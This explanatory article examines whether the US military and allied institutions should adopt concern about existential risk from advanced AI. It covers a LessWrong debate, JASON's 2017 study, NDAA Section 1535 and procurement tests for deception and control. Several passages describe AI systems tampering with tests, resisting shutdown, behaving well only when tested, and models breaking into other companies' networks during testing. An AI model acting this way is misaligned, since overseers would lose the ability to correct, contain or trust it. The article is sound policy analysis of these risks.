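# Should Military Institutions Take Up the Existential Risk from Advanced AI?

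## What would it mean for a military to adopt this concern?

Some researchers and officials believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most people who work on that risk have been at universities, charities and AI companies. Some of them want military institutions to work on it too, since defence ministries have more money, secrecy and public standing than any charity. Others fear that officers who hear how powerful AI may become will want it sooner, or that safety research will be classified. Most of the debate concerns the United States and its Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the present administration calls the Department of War.

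### The argument for existential risk

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The model produces an answer or takes an action, a scoring process rates the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make better-rated behaviour more likely. The score is always an imperfect measure of what the developers want. For example, a model being trained to make a program pass its tests can raise its score by writing correct code or by tampering with the tests. Training may therefore produce an AI system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, a problem called misalignment.

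This is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot, but the argument concerns systems that act for long periods without supervision and outdo people at planning, programming and persuasion. Whatever goal such a system has, it is more likely to achieve it if it stays in operation, acquires computing power and prevents people from changing the goal. A system that plans well enough will therefore treat a shutdown as an obstacle like any other, even if nobody programmed it with a survival instinct. It would also have reason to behave well during tests, so good test results would be weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The end point is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. If the system were a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, people might be unable to regain control. Humanity could die out, or survive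 without any say in its own future.

Critics dispute most of these steps. Some doubt that training produces systems with stable, far-reaching goals at all. Others accept that it may, but expect failures to appear early and be small enough for engineers to correct. Much therefore depends on whether a capable system would show its faults while people can still fix them. Recent incidents don't settle this question. AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing. The developers found out and reported it, which fits the more hopeful view, although the fact that the models overstepped at all fits the more worried one.

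Some security specialists now consider the argument alongside their older concerns. In *National Security & Defense*, a talk at a Washington gathering on AI, Kelly (2025) drew on Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre argues that a system combining autonomy, generality and intelligence is highly risky and that nobody should build one without a guarantee of keeping it secure, while a system that lacks one of these properties can remain a tool. Kelly then distinguished active loss of control, in which a powerful model overcomes its safeguards, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over more and more of their judgement until their oversight means little, without any hostile act by a machine. He also raised the possibility that large groups of AI agents might behave in ways that no single model does, much as an ant colony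 does things that no ant could, and said he had seen little analysis of it.

The usual worries about military AI differ from the worry about misalignment. An autonomous weapon may fire at the wrong people. A targeting program that worked on the test range may fail in an unfamiliar city. An enemy may use AI to attack networks or design a pathogen. Kelly also discussed some of these worries, including the fear that China's leaders, short of commanders with combat experience, might rely too heavily on AI advice in a war. In all these cases somebody has chosen to use a system for a particular job, and the harm comes from a mistake or a human enemy. More capable systems make most such mistakes rarer, but they make misalignment more dangerous because they are harder to stop. A misaligned system also need not be a weapon. It could be a general-purpose model that no armed force ever bought, running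 in a commercial data centre.

Catastrophe and misalignment are also separate concerns. In a book chapter on military AI as a global catastrophic risk, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke concentrate on swarms of autonomous weapons and on nuclear weapons, and list six ways AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. None of these dangers requires an AI system to escape human control. A military could therefore take AI catastrophe very seriously and rewrite its nuclear procedures without ever taking up the concern about misalignment. The two concerns overlap in passive loss of control, as when a commander defers to a machine out of habit.

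Some people also think the newer concern damages the older ones. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of "safety revisionism", saying they lower the standard that military systems have to meet by replacing established safety methods with vague substitutes and invoking speculative existential risks. This objection is strongest if the new concern displaces ordinary engineering checks, and much weaker if a military adds it to them.

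### The offices in the debate

Proposals to approach the American military tend to name three offices, and the three have quite different powers.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency is the Pentagon's specialist in weapons of mass destruction. According to its *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025), its mission is to deter strategic attack, to counter such weapons "and emerging threats", and to prevail against enemies who have them. The agency funds research, carries out inspections under arms control treaties, helps other countries secure or destroy dangerous materials, and runs 32 American stations that watch for nuclear explosions. Its teams also test the Pentagon's critical networks by attacking them as an enemy would. The agency could plausibly use this experience to fund safety research, probe AI systems for weaknesses, or one day help verify an agreement limiting them. AI risk might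 fit under "emerging threats", though the agency's list of goals includes AI as a tool for retrieving data and supporting decisions.

The office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy has little research money, but it writes documents that other parts of the Pentagon have to follow. Its staff draft defence strategy and guidance for war plans, and they represent the Pentagon when government departments work out a common position. The office also produced Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rulebook on autonomy in weapons. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the first version in 2012. A small group of officials turned a worry about future machines into a binding rule while few such machines existed, and advocates hope for roughly the same response to the existential risk from advanced AI.

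US Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM) is the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. In a staff briefing, USSTRATCOM (2015) gave its mission as deterring and detecting strategic attacks on the United States and its allies. *Gen. (Ret.) Anthony J. Cotton*, a profile of a former commander, says his responsibilities included nuclear command and control, the readiness of strategic forces, and the integration of space, cyber, missile defence and intelligence capabilities.

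The Commander's Initiative Group is the small staff that works directly for that commander. Many senior officers have one, under varying names. Galvin's *Assignment* (2015), a guide for newcomers in *Military Review*, warns them to expect a "broad and vague" job description. USFK's *Commander's Initiatives Group*, the web page of a similar group at another headquarters, US Forces Korea, gives a better idea of the work. Its telephone list includes two speechwriters, two analysts and two international relations posts. Such a group has no research budget and no command authority. It influences what a four-star general reads and says, and its papers can reach the general's desk without passing through the rest of the staff.

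Two other agencies come up often. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, could find out how far rival AI projects have come and help companies guard their models against theft. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research that may well fail but could produce large advances.

### The LessWrong question

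The proposal to win over these three offices comes from a question on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the risks of advanced AI. It probably dates from late 2022 or soon after, since a commenter described that autumn's American chip export controls as recent. The author asked what would happen if key scientists at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, influential career officials in the policy office, and the Commander's Initiative Group at Strategic Command all took the existential risk from misaligned AI very seriously. The author left out the Pentagon's own AI offices and claimed not to know whether the result would be good or bad on balance.

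The first reason in favour is money. The author put the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's budget at about $3 billion a year and thought the military could increase the resources for AI safety research tenfold overnight. Second, armed forces are themselves a source of the danger because they want more capable AI to compete with China, and leaders who understood the risk might choose their own research more carefully. The military is also good at keeping secrets and can press private companies to do the same, which could help stop advances in AI capability from spreading. The public trusts the military, so its concern would lend the subject legitimacy. Finally, the right official could appoint a leading safety researcher to run a government programme, much as Wernher von Braun led American rocket development, provided that somebody knew the civil service's hiring rules well enough.

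The reasons against are fewer, and they are mostly about execution. Officials who hear the case made badly may reject better versions later. The author considered this an easy mistake to make, because what persuades people in the technology industry does not persuade a government agency. Even a persuaded agency might spend heavily and noisily on useless work. A large programme would also bring layers of middle managers and the danger of a "moral maze", an organisation in which people advance by pleasing superiors and the quality of the research hardly matters.

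The author does not give these reasons equal weight. When pressed in the replies, the author said that military involvement could be a large net benefit even if the military's alignment research were worthless. The author argued that policies to slow AI down already exist on paper and lack only legitimacy, which the armed forces could supply. On that view, the tenfold budget is an added benefit, and the objection that money would be wasted does not address the main argument.

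Caleb W, a commenter who argued that militaries should take up the concern, said that managing powerful AI once it exists will require national security agencies, because it will involve competition between states, protection of information and enforcement. Caleb W also said that the American government may build such systems itself, in which case its officials should understand the risks. The commenter saw a bad first impression as a risk to manage, and suggested starting modestly, with analysts and programme managers reading introductory papers on alignment and working out which AI systems deserve regulatory attention.

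A less friendly reply drew on *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book on coercion, to argue that once powerful Americans visibly care about preventing something, a rival can threaten it to extract concessions. Caleb W doubted that such second-order harm could outweigh the benefit of caring, and the author added that it would be a great improvement if China sometimes helped to slow AI in return for favours. Another participant feared an AI aligned with the values of the Chinese state about as much as a misaligned one. Anyone who shares that fear has little reason to want a military's alignment research to succeed. The author replied that even a hostile faction's values overlap with one's own far more than a misaligned system's would.

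The boldest claim in the question is that persuading fewer than ten people on the merits would be enough, because everyone else would follow. A sceptic answered that nobody builds a military to be easy to steer, since foreign intelligence services would exploit the weakness. The sceptic also compared seeking legitimacy this way to spending a trillion dollars on one gold toilet seat. The author was instead picturing more than a thousand headquarters, each partly independent and pursuing its own interests. The author thought that perhaps ten of them had the standing and could get the resources, and that winning over any one of those ten would be enough and might take six months.

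The author offered no case in which this had happened, and what the offices do supports only part of it. A handful of people can certainly put a subject in front of a commander, which is the purpose of an initiatives group. Redirecting research money is harder. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency spends its research funds through set budget categories and ties them to countering weapons of mass destruction, so a few convinced scientists could start a study but could hardly redirect a programme. Personal conviction also leaves with the person who holds it, so if ten people were enough to turn an institution towards a concern, their successors could turn it away again. The agency's own leadership was temporary in November 2025, when it reported that both its director and its executive director were serving in an acting capacity.

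### Three levels of adoption

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "adopt", which can mean anything from holding a single briefing to creating a new agency. This section separates three levels of adoption.

At the level of awareness, officials learn of the risk and include it in briefings and threat assessments. For example, Pentagon contracts called for AI companies to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about their coming models so that the Pentagon could avoid strategic surprise, according to the AI Now Institute, which cites reporting by *The Intercept*. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and called for independent assessment. Such forecasts also might not address existential risk, since "risks" from new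 models could include loss of control or only cyberattacks by foreign states.

A military can adopt this concern at the level of resources by committing funds, staff or testing capacity. In early 2026, DARPA funded a small trial in which the company AE Studio offered six alignment researchers a team of engineers for two weeks each, with a possible three-month extension for promising ideas. This is a real commitment, but it is tiny compared with the tenfold increase in the LessWrong question.

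At the level of responsibility, an institution holds the lead role and has authority over others. The clearest example comes from nuclear weapons rather than AI. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency traces its origins to the Manhattan Project, which Congress divided in 1946 between a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a military organisation. The military side stored, maintained, guarded and transported the weapons it kept. Today the agency oversees the Navy's and Air Force's nuclear inspections and reports independently on whether the inspectors follow their own rules. An equivalent for AI would be an office that could stop another part of the military from fielding a system or require a company to meet a containment standard.

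The arguments support different levels of adoption. Restraint in the military's own research requires little more than awareness among the people who run the programmes. Tenfold funding and a von Braun of AI safety require resources, and the complaint about useless spending applies only at this level. Forcing secrecy on private companies requires legal authority, so it belongs at the level of responsibility. Legitimacy is harder to place because a general's speech costs nothing, but the public may discount it if no money or staff follow.

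The dangers do not simply grow with the level of adoption. The first briefing can spoil the military's reception of the concern or create an attention hazard, in which a warning draws people to the capability it warns about. In a 2018 debate, the researchers Seth Baum and Jade Leung disputed whether armed forces would respond with caution or haste. Harm from a badly designed lead agency would come later and last longer, because the agency would have a mandate and a budget to defend. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, argues that how a government gets involved in AI, on what terms and with what aim, matters as much as whether it does. One can consistently want every nuclear commander to understand loss of control, support a modest research fund at DARPA, and oppose giving the Pentagon any authority over civilian laboratories.

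## How far have defence institutions already gone?

By 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office was asking JASON about the existential risk from AI. JASON is a group of independent scientists, mostly academics, who have advised the American government on defence since 1960. Its *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) dismissed the fears as uninformed. Less than nine years later, Congress ordered some of the Pentagon's most senior officials to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do. The Pentagon has since renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, which is probably the smallest of these steps, although it sounds like the biggest.

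### What JASON told the Pentagon

The research office was interested in AGI mainly because it wanted to have it. In its instructions to JASON, the office noted that existing robots did well in tidy, well-specified settings and badly in the open, uncertain ones where armed forces operate. Its remedy was to "develop the science base" for general machine intelligence. It then set four questions, three of them about how far the research had come. In the fourth, the office cited a January 2015 open letter in which prominent scientists had warned about the pitfalls of AI, and asked whether people could trust such systems and whether engineers could build in enough control to make them do what people want.

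JASON quoted two signatories of the letter. The physicist Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, and Elon Musk had described AI as humanity's biggest existential threat. JASON replied that such claims "seem at best uninformed" to most computer scientists.

JASON argued that the alarming predictions were all about AGI, a small research area with far more publicity than results. The real advances of the previous few years had come from deep learning, in which engineers train large artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. Those advances had come one domain at a time (recognising images, transcribing speech, playing Go), and JASON expected them to affect AGI "only modestly". JASON also cited a panel of prominent AI researchers who had found no cause to regard AI as an imminent threat, because nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own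 or was likely to do so soon.

JASON also thought the word "autonomy" had misled the public. The Navy had a drone that could land on an aircraft carrier, DARPA had an unmanned ship that could track submarines, and South Korea had a robot sentry that could demand a password and shoot anyone who failed to give it. These systems followed rules, however complicated, and did not set their own goals. JASON denied that they were even a small step towards machines that would.

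JASON's argument is mostly about timing. If AGI is far off, a defence department can reasonably leave it to others for now, but JASON's reasoning doesn't show that AGI would be safe once built. The forecast has also held up poorly. Today's general-purpose models are deep neural networks trained on enormous data sets, so AI became more general by the route JASON expected to contribute little. The claim about goals has held up better, since researchers still dispute whether training produces systems with stable aims of their own.

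JASON heard the other side before reaching its view. Its list of briefings includes one on the prospects for general intelligence by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who was already among the best-known academics warning about misaligned AI.

The more durable part of the study concerns what JASON called the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability, accountability and verifiability. Deep learning was weak on all of them, and JASON thought the weakness was fundamental. A neural network approximates an extremely complicated function with millions of dimensions, so it can fail in ways that people have little intuition for and engineers have no established practice for catching. On the research office's fourth question, JASON answered that methods for verifying AI systems were immature. It advised testers to probe beyond the expected range of behaviour, because commercial experience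 had shown how hard it is to anticipate every serious error.

People who worry about misalignment start from much the same observation, that developers cannot inspect a trained network and confirm what it has learned to do. JASON saw an immature engineering discipline and recommended that the Pentagon help it mature. It also recommended "modest" spending on AGI, since the field was not moving quickly. So the advisers who dismissed the danger also gave the Pentagon a reason not to pursue AGI. If they had called AGI dangerous and close, they would have been telling an office that already wanted AGI that it might soon get it.

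### Responsible AI and its three members of staff

The Pentagon took up the engineering half of JASON's advice over the following years. In February 2020 it adopted ethical principles for AI, one of which is that systems should be "governable", meaning that people should be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is the closest that early Pentagon policy came to addressing loss of control, although the drafters had the weapons and software of the time in mind. In 2022 the Pentagon followed with a plan of 64 tasks for putting the principles into practice. It calls the whole effort Responsible AI, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office led it.

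*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes Responsible AI as the Pentagon's way of ensuring that AI is safe and trustworthy, "with a goal of speeding AI adoption". In this view, safety work helps the military field more AI sooner, because commanders use systems they trust. That gives officials a sensible reason to fix an unreliable targeting program, but much less reason to look for dangers that might count against building a system at all.

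*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the GAO's finding that by February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts for this work. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each member of staff. With every post filled, there would have been about 38 each. This ratio somewhat overstates the office's workload, since the armed services and defence agencies carry out most of the checks themselves and the central office mainly provides guidance. But several services and agencies had missed that guidance. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which quotes the auditors at length, reports that the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the Pentagon told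 the auditors that they had run into problems in those months that the council could have helped with.

Bot Mutiny adds that 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete in April 2026, and that the office thought it was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a reorganisation. The auditors recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both. The auditors also surveyed ten military organisations, asking each about one use of AI. One of the ten was the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which is also one of the three offices in the LessWrong question. Nine of the ten had set up bodies to oversee AI or had begun to do so. The auditors warned that the survey was too small to represent the whole department.

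None of this was work on existential risk, but Responsible AI is the nearest thing the Pentagon has had to a home for that concern. It also shows how a safety programme can fare after an institution has formally adopted it. The programme had principles, a plan, a division and authorised posts, but it lacked people to fill the posts, and its council did not meet for about half a year or more.

The Pentagon has also changed what it means by "responsible" AI. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued a strategy that called for an "AI first" fighting force on a wartime footing. According to the GAO's summary, Responsible AI now includes using models without company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic stems from this issue. The strategy leaves the older principles in place, but an official who reads it would conclude that the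 pressing risk is having too little AI or having it too late.

### The committee that Congress ordered

The clearest move towards adoption came from Congress rather than the Pentagon. Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy and often orders the Pentagon to create offices or write reports. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026.

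The committee's members are unusually senior for a group that studies a technology nobody has yet built. They decide what the armed forces buy and how they pay for it. The co-chairs are the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who is the department's second-highest civilian, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is its second-highest officer. The other members include the deputy heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau. The chief AI officer and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance also have seats.

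None of the three offices named in the LessWrong question is on the list. Congress included four under secretaries but not the one for policy, whose staff write the rules on autonomous weapons. It also left out Strategic Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Pentagon's independent director of operational testing. The Secretary may add representatives of any other part of the department, so all of them could still take part. But Congress built the committee around buying and using AI, and anyone trying to influence it would need contacts in different offices from those in the LessWrong question.

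Congress gave the committee six jobs. It must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or reach AGI, and for reducing their risks. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to such systems, from today's frontier models and AI agents to chips that imitate the brain. The third and fourth jobs are to assess where America's adversaries are heading and whether they are pursuing AGI, and to plan defences against their use of it. The last two are to study how advanced AI would affect military networks and future commanders, and to write a strategy for adopting the technology while accounting for its risks.

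That strategy contains the passage that comes closest to addressing loss of control. The committee must consider how commanders would keep oversight of their missions when they use AI, and whether people could override the AI "through technical, policy, or other operational controls". It must also propose safeguards that prevent misuse and keep "appropriate human decision making" in place "to the extent practical".

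The section does not mention misalignment or extinction, and "misuse" refers to what people do with a system. A reader already worried about misalignment will take the override clause as a reason to ask what happens when a capable system resists correction. An officer without that worry could satisfy the clause with a chapter on jammed communications and badly designed control panels. The clause leaves room to study resistance to correction, the hardest part of the subject, but Congress has not required anyone to do so.

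Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced the original bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), in July of that year. Much of its wording survives in the act, and the members and deadlines are nearly identical.

| | Rounds's bill (July 2025) | Section 1535 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
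| Definition of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None, although the text uses the term |
| First duty | Analyse the technologies that would support AGI | Write a policy that covers governance and risk as well as adoption |
| Strategy | Adopting AGI, with "ethical and policy guardrails" | "Risk-informed adoption, governance, and oversight", with technical guardrails too |
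| Human override | Not mentioned | Assess whether people could override AI |
| Money | New ways of funding, such as loans and purchase commitments | Broad estimates of funds, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Rounds's version was mostly a plan for getting AGI and for countering an enemy who had it. During the autumn, lawmakers added nearly all of the text on risk and human control, and dropped the financing ideas that would have helped the Pentagon buy the technology quickly. They also dropped the definition of AGI, which gives the committee more freedom to decide whether to concentrate on systems that outdo people at almost everything or on the chatbots expected next year.

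DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* covered the provision when negotiators from the two chambers published their compromise text. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Pentagon has formed the committee or that it has met. If the Pentagon formed it by the April deadline, the law required the committee to meet at least twice by the start of October. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way, because Congress did not require one and a group of existing officials can begin work with an internal memo. But the Pentagon publicised many other AI decisions in the same months, and a similar group, the council for Responsible AI, had already stopped meeting.

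The Deputy Secretary must report on the committee's findings to the defence committees of Congress by 31 January 2027. The report may have a secret annex, but the Pentagon must publish the rest.

### A new name for AI

President Donald Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the federal government (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the new term covers whatever American law already defines as AI. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep their wording. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. A week before the order, Trump had argued at the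 United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

In November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. It said the office's mission, programmes, contracts and partnerships would continue unchanged (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). The office still runs the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders combine intelligence and direct operations. The office has no new duty to study AI that exceeds human ability.

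However, the public now has less information about the office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website listed only two officials, the head and the principal deputy, while earlier versions had named others. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of Maven. An anonymous source told Vincent that Maven's director had left the post and that several other senior posts were empty. This may be ordinary disorder during a reorganisation, but outsiders now find it harder to tell whether anyone at the office works on the risks of advanced AI, or whether it has filled its Responsible AI vacancies.

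Two earlier changes did affect the mission but attracted less attention than the renaming, which altered nothing. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the AI office below the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, so its head no longer reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. The strategy of January 2026 then required the whole department to speed up.

The new label also makes the existential concern harder to discuss, because much of the worry about extinction is about superintelligence in the researchers' sense. An official who now writes a memo on "the risks of Super Intelligence" could mean a rogue superintelligence or a faulty spreadsheet assistant. The steering committee will face this problem if its report follows the order, since its subject is AI more advanced than anything that exists, and the government's term for that now covers all AI. Practice is uneven so far. *Trump's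 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December. It also quotes Trump as saying of the technology that "sometimes it might be too super" and that people have to be a little careful with it. The commander-in-chief was defending the new name when he said this, but he did at least acknowledge danger in passing.

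On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under both Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). He had met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before. The Force is to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers. Clayton may allow the companies to set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws 2026).

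Unlike the renamed office, the Force therefore has a job to do that includes safety. But it is not a military body. Neither of its heads works for the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's technology chief is reportedly only a member. The government has given its most visible new role in AI safety to an intelligence chief and a trade regulator, and may pass part of it on to the companies.

*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that in September, meanwhile, the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This suggests that the department's leaders think slowing down should depend on what rivals do. They may still take the danger seriously, since one can believe that advanced AI is very risky and refuse to slow down alone.

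### Other countries

Less is on the public record outside the United States, but it shows a similar pattern, with more work on controlling military systems than on preparing for AI that escapes control. NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. Its principles include governability, defined much as the Pentagon defines it. This commits the allies to sound engineering practice, but it relies on the off switch working, and the argument about misalignment is that the switch might not work on an advanced AI.

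Britain has gone further, but mostly through civilians. Its 2021 National AI Strategy said that the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously, an unusually direct statement for any government at the time. In 2023 Britain created what is now the AI Security Institute to test frontier models, and put it in the science ministry. The Ministry of Defence's research laboratory works with the institute to assess the risks of frontier AI, so defence scientists can contribute without their ministry having to lead.

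France has a dedicated defence agency for AI and plans to open an international military AI centre, according to a Military AI headline from November 2026. Either could take up the risk of losing control of advanced AI, though neither needs to do so to justify its existence.

China's most relevant commitment concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The commitment addresses the danger of handing a catastrophic decision to a machine, but not the danger of a model escaping from a civilian data centre. The Chinese armed forces publish little about their internal procedures, so it is hard to say whether their planners have considered loss of control more broadly. The lack of published work is not good evidence that they haven't.

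### Where each step falls

On the three levels from the previous section, the JASON study counts as awareness without adoption, because the Pentagon raised the question but its advisers told it not to worry. Responsible AI reached the level of resources, with a plan and paid posts, but it addressed a concern other than existential risk, and the GAO's figures show that much of the commitment had not been carried out. NATO's principles also address a different concern, the reliability of military systems, and the Chinese–American statement on nuclear weapons covers human judgement in one extremely dangerous setting.

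Section 1535 is the hardest to place. Taken literally, it mandates awareness by requiring senior people to meet, think about AGI and report. Congress gave the committee no budget and no power to stop a programme or set conditions for a company, but its members have such powers in their ordinary jobs. If the meetings persuaded the Deputy Secretary, he could direct money and write binding policy without any further law. That would be the first real test of the LessWrong author's hope that a few converts would be enough. If he were not persuaded, he could meet the requirement with a document his staff had written.

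The renaming order and the Super Intelligence Office belong on none of the levels. The Super Intelligence Force comes closer to responsibility but, like Britain's institute, sits outside the armed forces. The main exception is the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon. Heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a June 2026 order that gives the agency the job of evaluating new frontier models, although companies take part voluntarily. DARPA's small trial with six alignment researchers is the clearest case of defence money going to misalignment itself.

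The section that created the steering committee expires on 31 December 2027, eleven months after the report is due. Any lasting responsibility for advanced AI will therefore need a new law or a Pentagon decision to continue the work without one.

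## What would change in military practice?

If the steering committee's meetings persuaded the Deputy Secretary that people might one day lose control of an advanced AI system, he would have to change purchasing rules, weapons policy and emergency plans. The military would no longer treat good behaviour in a test as proof of good behaviour in service, and it would decide beforehand who acts if the off switch fails. The Deputy Secretary could order some of these changes himself, but others would require action by the President, Congress or a foreign government.

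### Buying AI models

The Pentagon gets its general-purpose AI mostly from companies that sell similar models to the public. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the Pentagon and other national security agencies to give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". It gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures accordingly. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a move from putting governance first to putting speed first.

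That is a fair description of the tone, but the memorandum also requires the AI that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. A steerable system is therefore close to what researchers call an aligned one. The government has already asked for the right property, but how a buyer would check for it remains unresolved.

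In an ordinary acceptance test, testers give the model a sample of the work it will do and count its errors. A buyer worried about loss of control would add two other kinds of test. In a deception test, testers stage a situation where the model could do better by misleading its supervisors or avoiding a monitor, and record how often it does so. In a control test, they assume the model is untrustworthy and check whether safeguards, such as limited permissions or human approval of risky steps, would still stop it from causing harm.

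Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) recommends adding both kinds to the test and evaluation that the Pentagon already carries out before fielding a system. Officials would set an acceptable failure rate in the test plan before testing, then compare the results with it. Apollo has an interest in the recommendation because it evaluates models for this kind of behaviour, but the proposal is practical because it needs no new agency.

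Showing that failures are rare takes many trials, however. If a model gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Suppose the plan tolerates one evasion of oversight in 10,000 tasks. A clean run of 1,000 tasks is consistent with a rate thirty times higher, and testers would need about 30,000 clean tasks to meet the standard. Even then, the result assumes that the model behaves in service as it does under test, which is in doubt. Control tests help because they measure the safeguards and depend less on the model behaving honestly.

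The obvious place for this work is Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires a team from across the Pentagon, led by the chief AI officer, to write a standard framework for assessing the models in use and guidelines for judging future ones. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that helped keep the provision in the final act, the team must also set up a process for approving uses of AI and assess riskier uses in more depth. The connection to misaligned behaviour is Apollo's own. The duties the two groups list are general, and a framework that covered only accuracy and cybersecurity would probably satisfy them.

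Grading by use also works better for ordinary mistakes than for loss of control. An error in a travel memo matters less than an error in a target list, but the danger from loss of control depends on what the model can do and which networks it can reach. ARI calls logistics a lower-risk application, which is reasonable if the concern is late shipments. However, a very capable agent with access to every supply database in the armed forces would deserve close attention whatever its job. The team could fix this by also grading each model's abilities and access, and the Secretary could make the grades binding on the armed services.

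The memorandum gave the Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, until early October 2026 to submit standard test methods for AI in national security. White House officials are to review the methods, which may be classified, so outsiders might never learn whether they include tests for deception.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from a supplier that cuts off service during a war. But a developer with thousands of other customers may well be the first to notice that a model has started to misbehave. A military that took loss of control seriously could keep the rule and appoint a duty officer who can approve an emergency shutdown within minutes.

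### Weapons policy

The Department of Defense's current directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), allows them but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions. The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch a system's functions on and off. Senior officials must approve most weapons that would choose and attack targets without further human input, first before development starts and again before fielding.

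The word "appropriate" leaves much open. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it a flexible term. Allies' wording is no more precise. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, presents the American wording alongside the British and NATO versions, and British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement".

For loss of control, the directive's scope matters more than its wording. The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It therefore exempts a general-purpose model in a data centre and an AI agent that searches foreign networks for weaknesses, which are the kinds of systems that the argument about misalignment concerns. A small attack drone gets the full review, although it runs a narrow program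 on limited hardware and could hardly copy itself to another machine.

The most useful change would be a second directive, or a new chapter of the existing one, for any AI system that can act by itself across a network. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* takes a step in that direction by proposing that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That definition would bring more AI under review, but not agents that defend networks or write code.

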